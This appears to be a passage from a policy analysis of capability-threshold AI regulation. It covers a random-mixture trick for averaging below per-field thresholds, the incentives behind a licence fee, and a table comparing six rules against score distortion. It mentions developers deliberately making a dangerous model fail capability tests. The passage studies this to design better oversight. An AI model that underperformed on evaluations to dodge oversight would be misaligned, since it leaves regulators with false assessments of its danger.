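A law with several capability thresholds can violate this condition. Suppose it imposes extra duties on any model that solves at least 60% of the tasks in either cybersecurity or biology. Model A solves 70% of the cybersecurity tasks and 40% of the biology tasks, while model B does the reverse, so each model triggers the duties. But a service that picks one of the two at random for each request would solve 55% of the tasks in each field and avoid the duties. A malicious user who kept asking would still soon reach the more dangerous model.

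The regulator could treat every mixture like this as dangerous, but that would also catch an ordinary model that solved 55% of the tasks in both fields. A threshold of 55% for the average of the two scores would catch A, B and the mixture, but it would miss a model that solved 80% of the cyber tasks and 20% of the biology tasks, which averages only 50%. Mixing isn't a problem for a law that sets one threshold for one average score, because a mixture of two models that score above 60 can't average below 60.

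The result is useful for finding loopholes, but it depends on strong assumptions. Developers must care about expected profit and know whether their models comply. The fee and the limit on earnings must also hold in practice. If a developer could earn $1 billion by passing, a 10% chance would be worth $100 million, so paying $10 million to try would be very profitable on average. California's and the EU's current rules have no such limit on earnings.

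Test results must also reflect how the model behaves in real use. If a developer can deliberately make a dangerous model fail capability tests, the licence will reward the developer for doing so. Singh and colleagues tested their ideas on fairness rules and on image classifiers that identified birds partly from the background, but not on dangerous capabilities. With a fee of 15 and a limit of 250, the classifier that relied less on backgrounds reached the limit, while the other couldn't recover the fee.

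### How the six rules compare

The table covers each rule separately, but several work better together. For example, self-reporting needs audits to make it risky for developers not to report, and graded duties reduce the penalties that audits need to be effective.

| Rule | Effect on real capability | Effect on score distortion | Main cost | Comparability between companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
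| Graded duties | Smaller cuts by more developers | Less pressure near a threshold, but more developers gain from small understatements | Matching safeguards to many score levels | Poor without a common test, because a point must mean the same everywhere |
| Two-stage trigger | Developers may still stop below the capability threshold | Removes the gain from not testing, but not from testing badly | Testing some harmless models | Clear rules on who must test, but scores may still differ in meaning |
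| Duties on the company | Little effect unless safeguards still depend on scores | A low score no longer removes a company from coverage | Overseeing a company's procedures as well as its models | Equal coverage for companies of similar size, with no common measure of capability |
| Audits of elicitation | May lead developers to build weaker models instead of hiding capability | Potentially the largest reduction, if detection is likely and penalties are high | Skilled auditors, access to models and repeated tests | Good if auditors use the same methods at every company |
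| Protection for self-reported findings | Little direct effect | Helps correct earlier scores, though serious findings may stay hidden | Some lost penalties and an independent body to handle reports | Weak, because more reports may mean more honesty instead of more danger |
| Stated assumptions | Depends on what happens when the justification is weak | Makes careless testing and early stopping harder to defend | Expert review and possible delays | Better, because reviewers can see why the tests differ |
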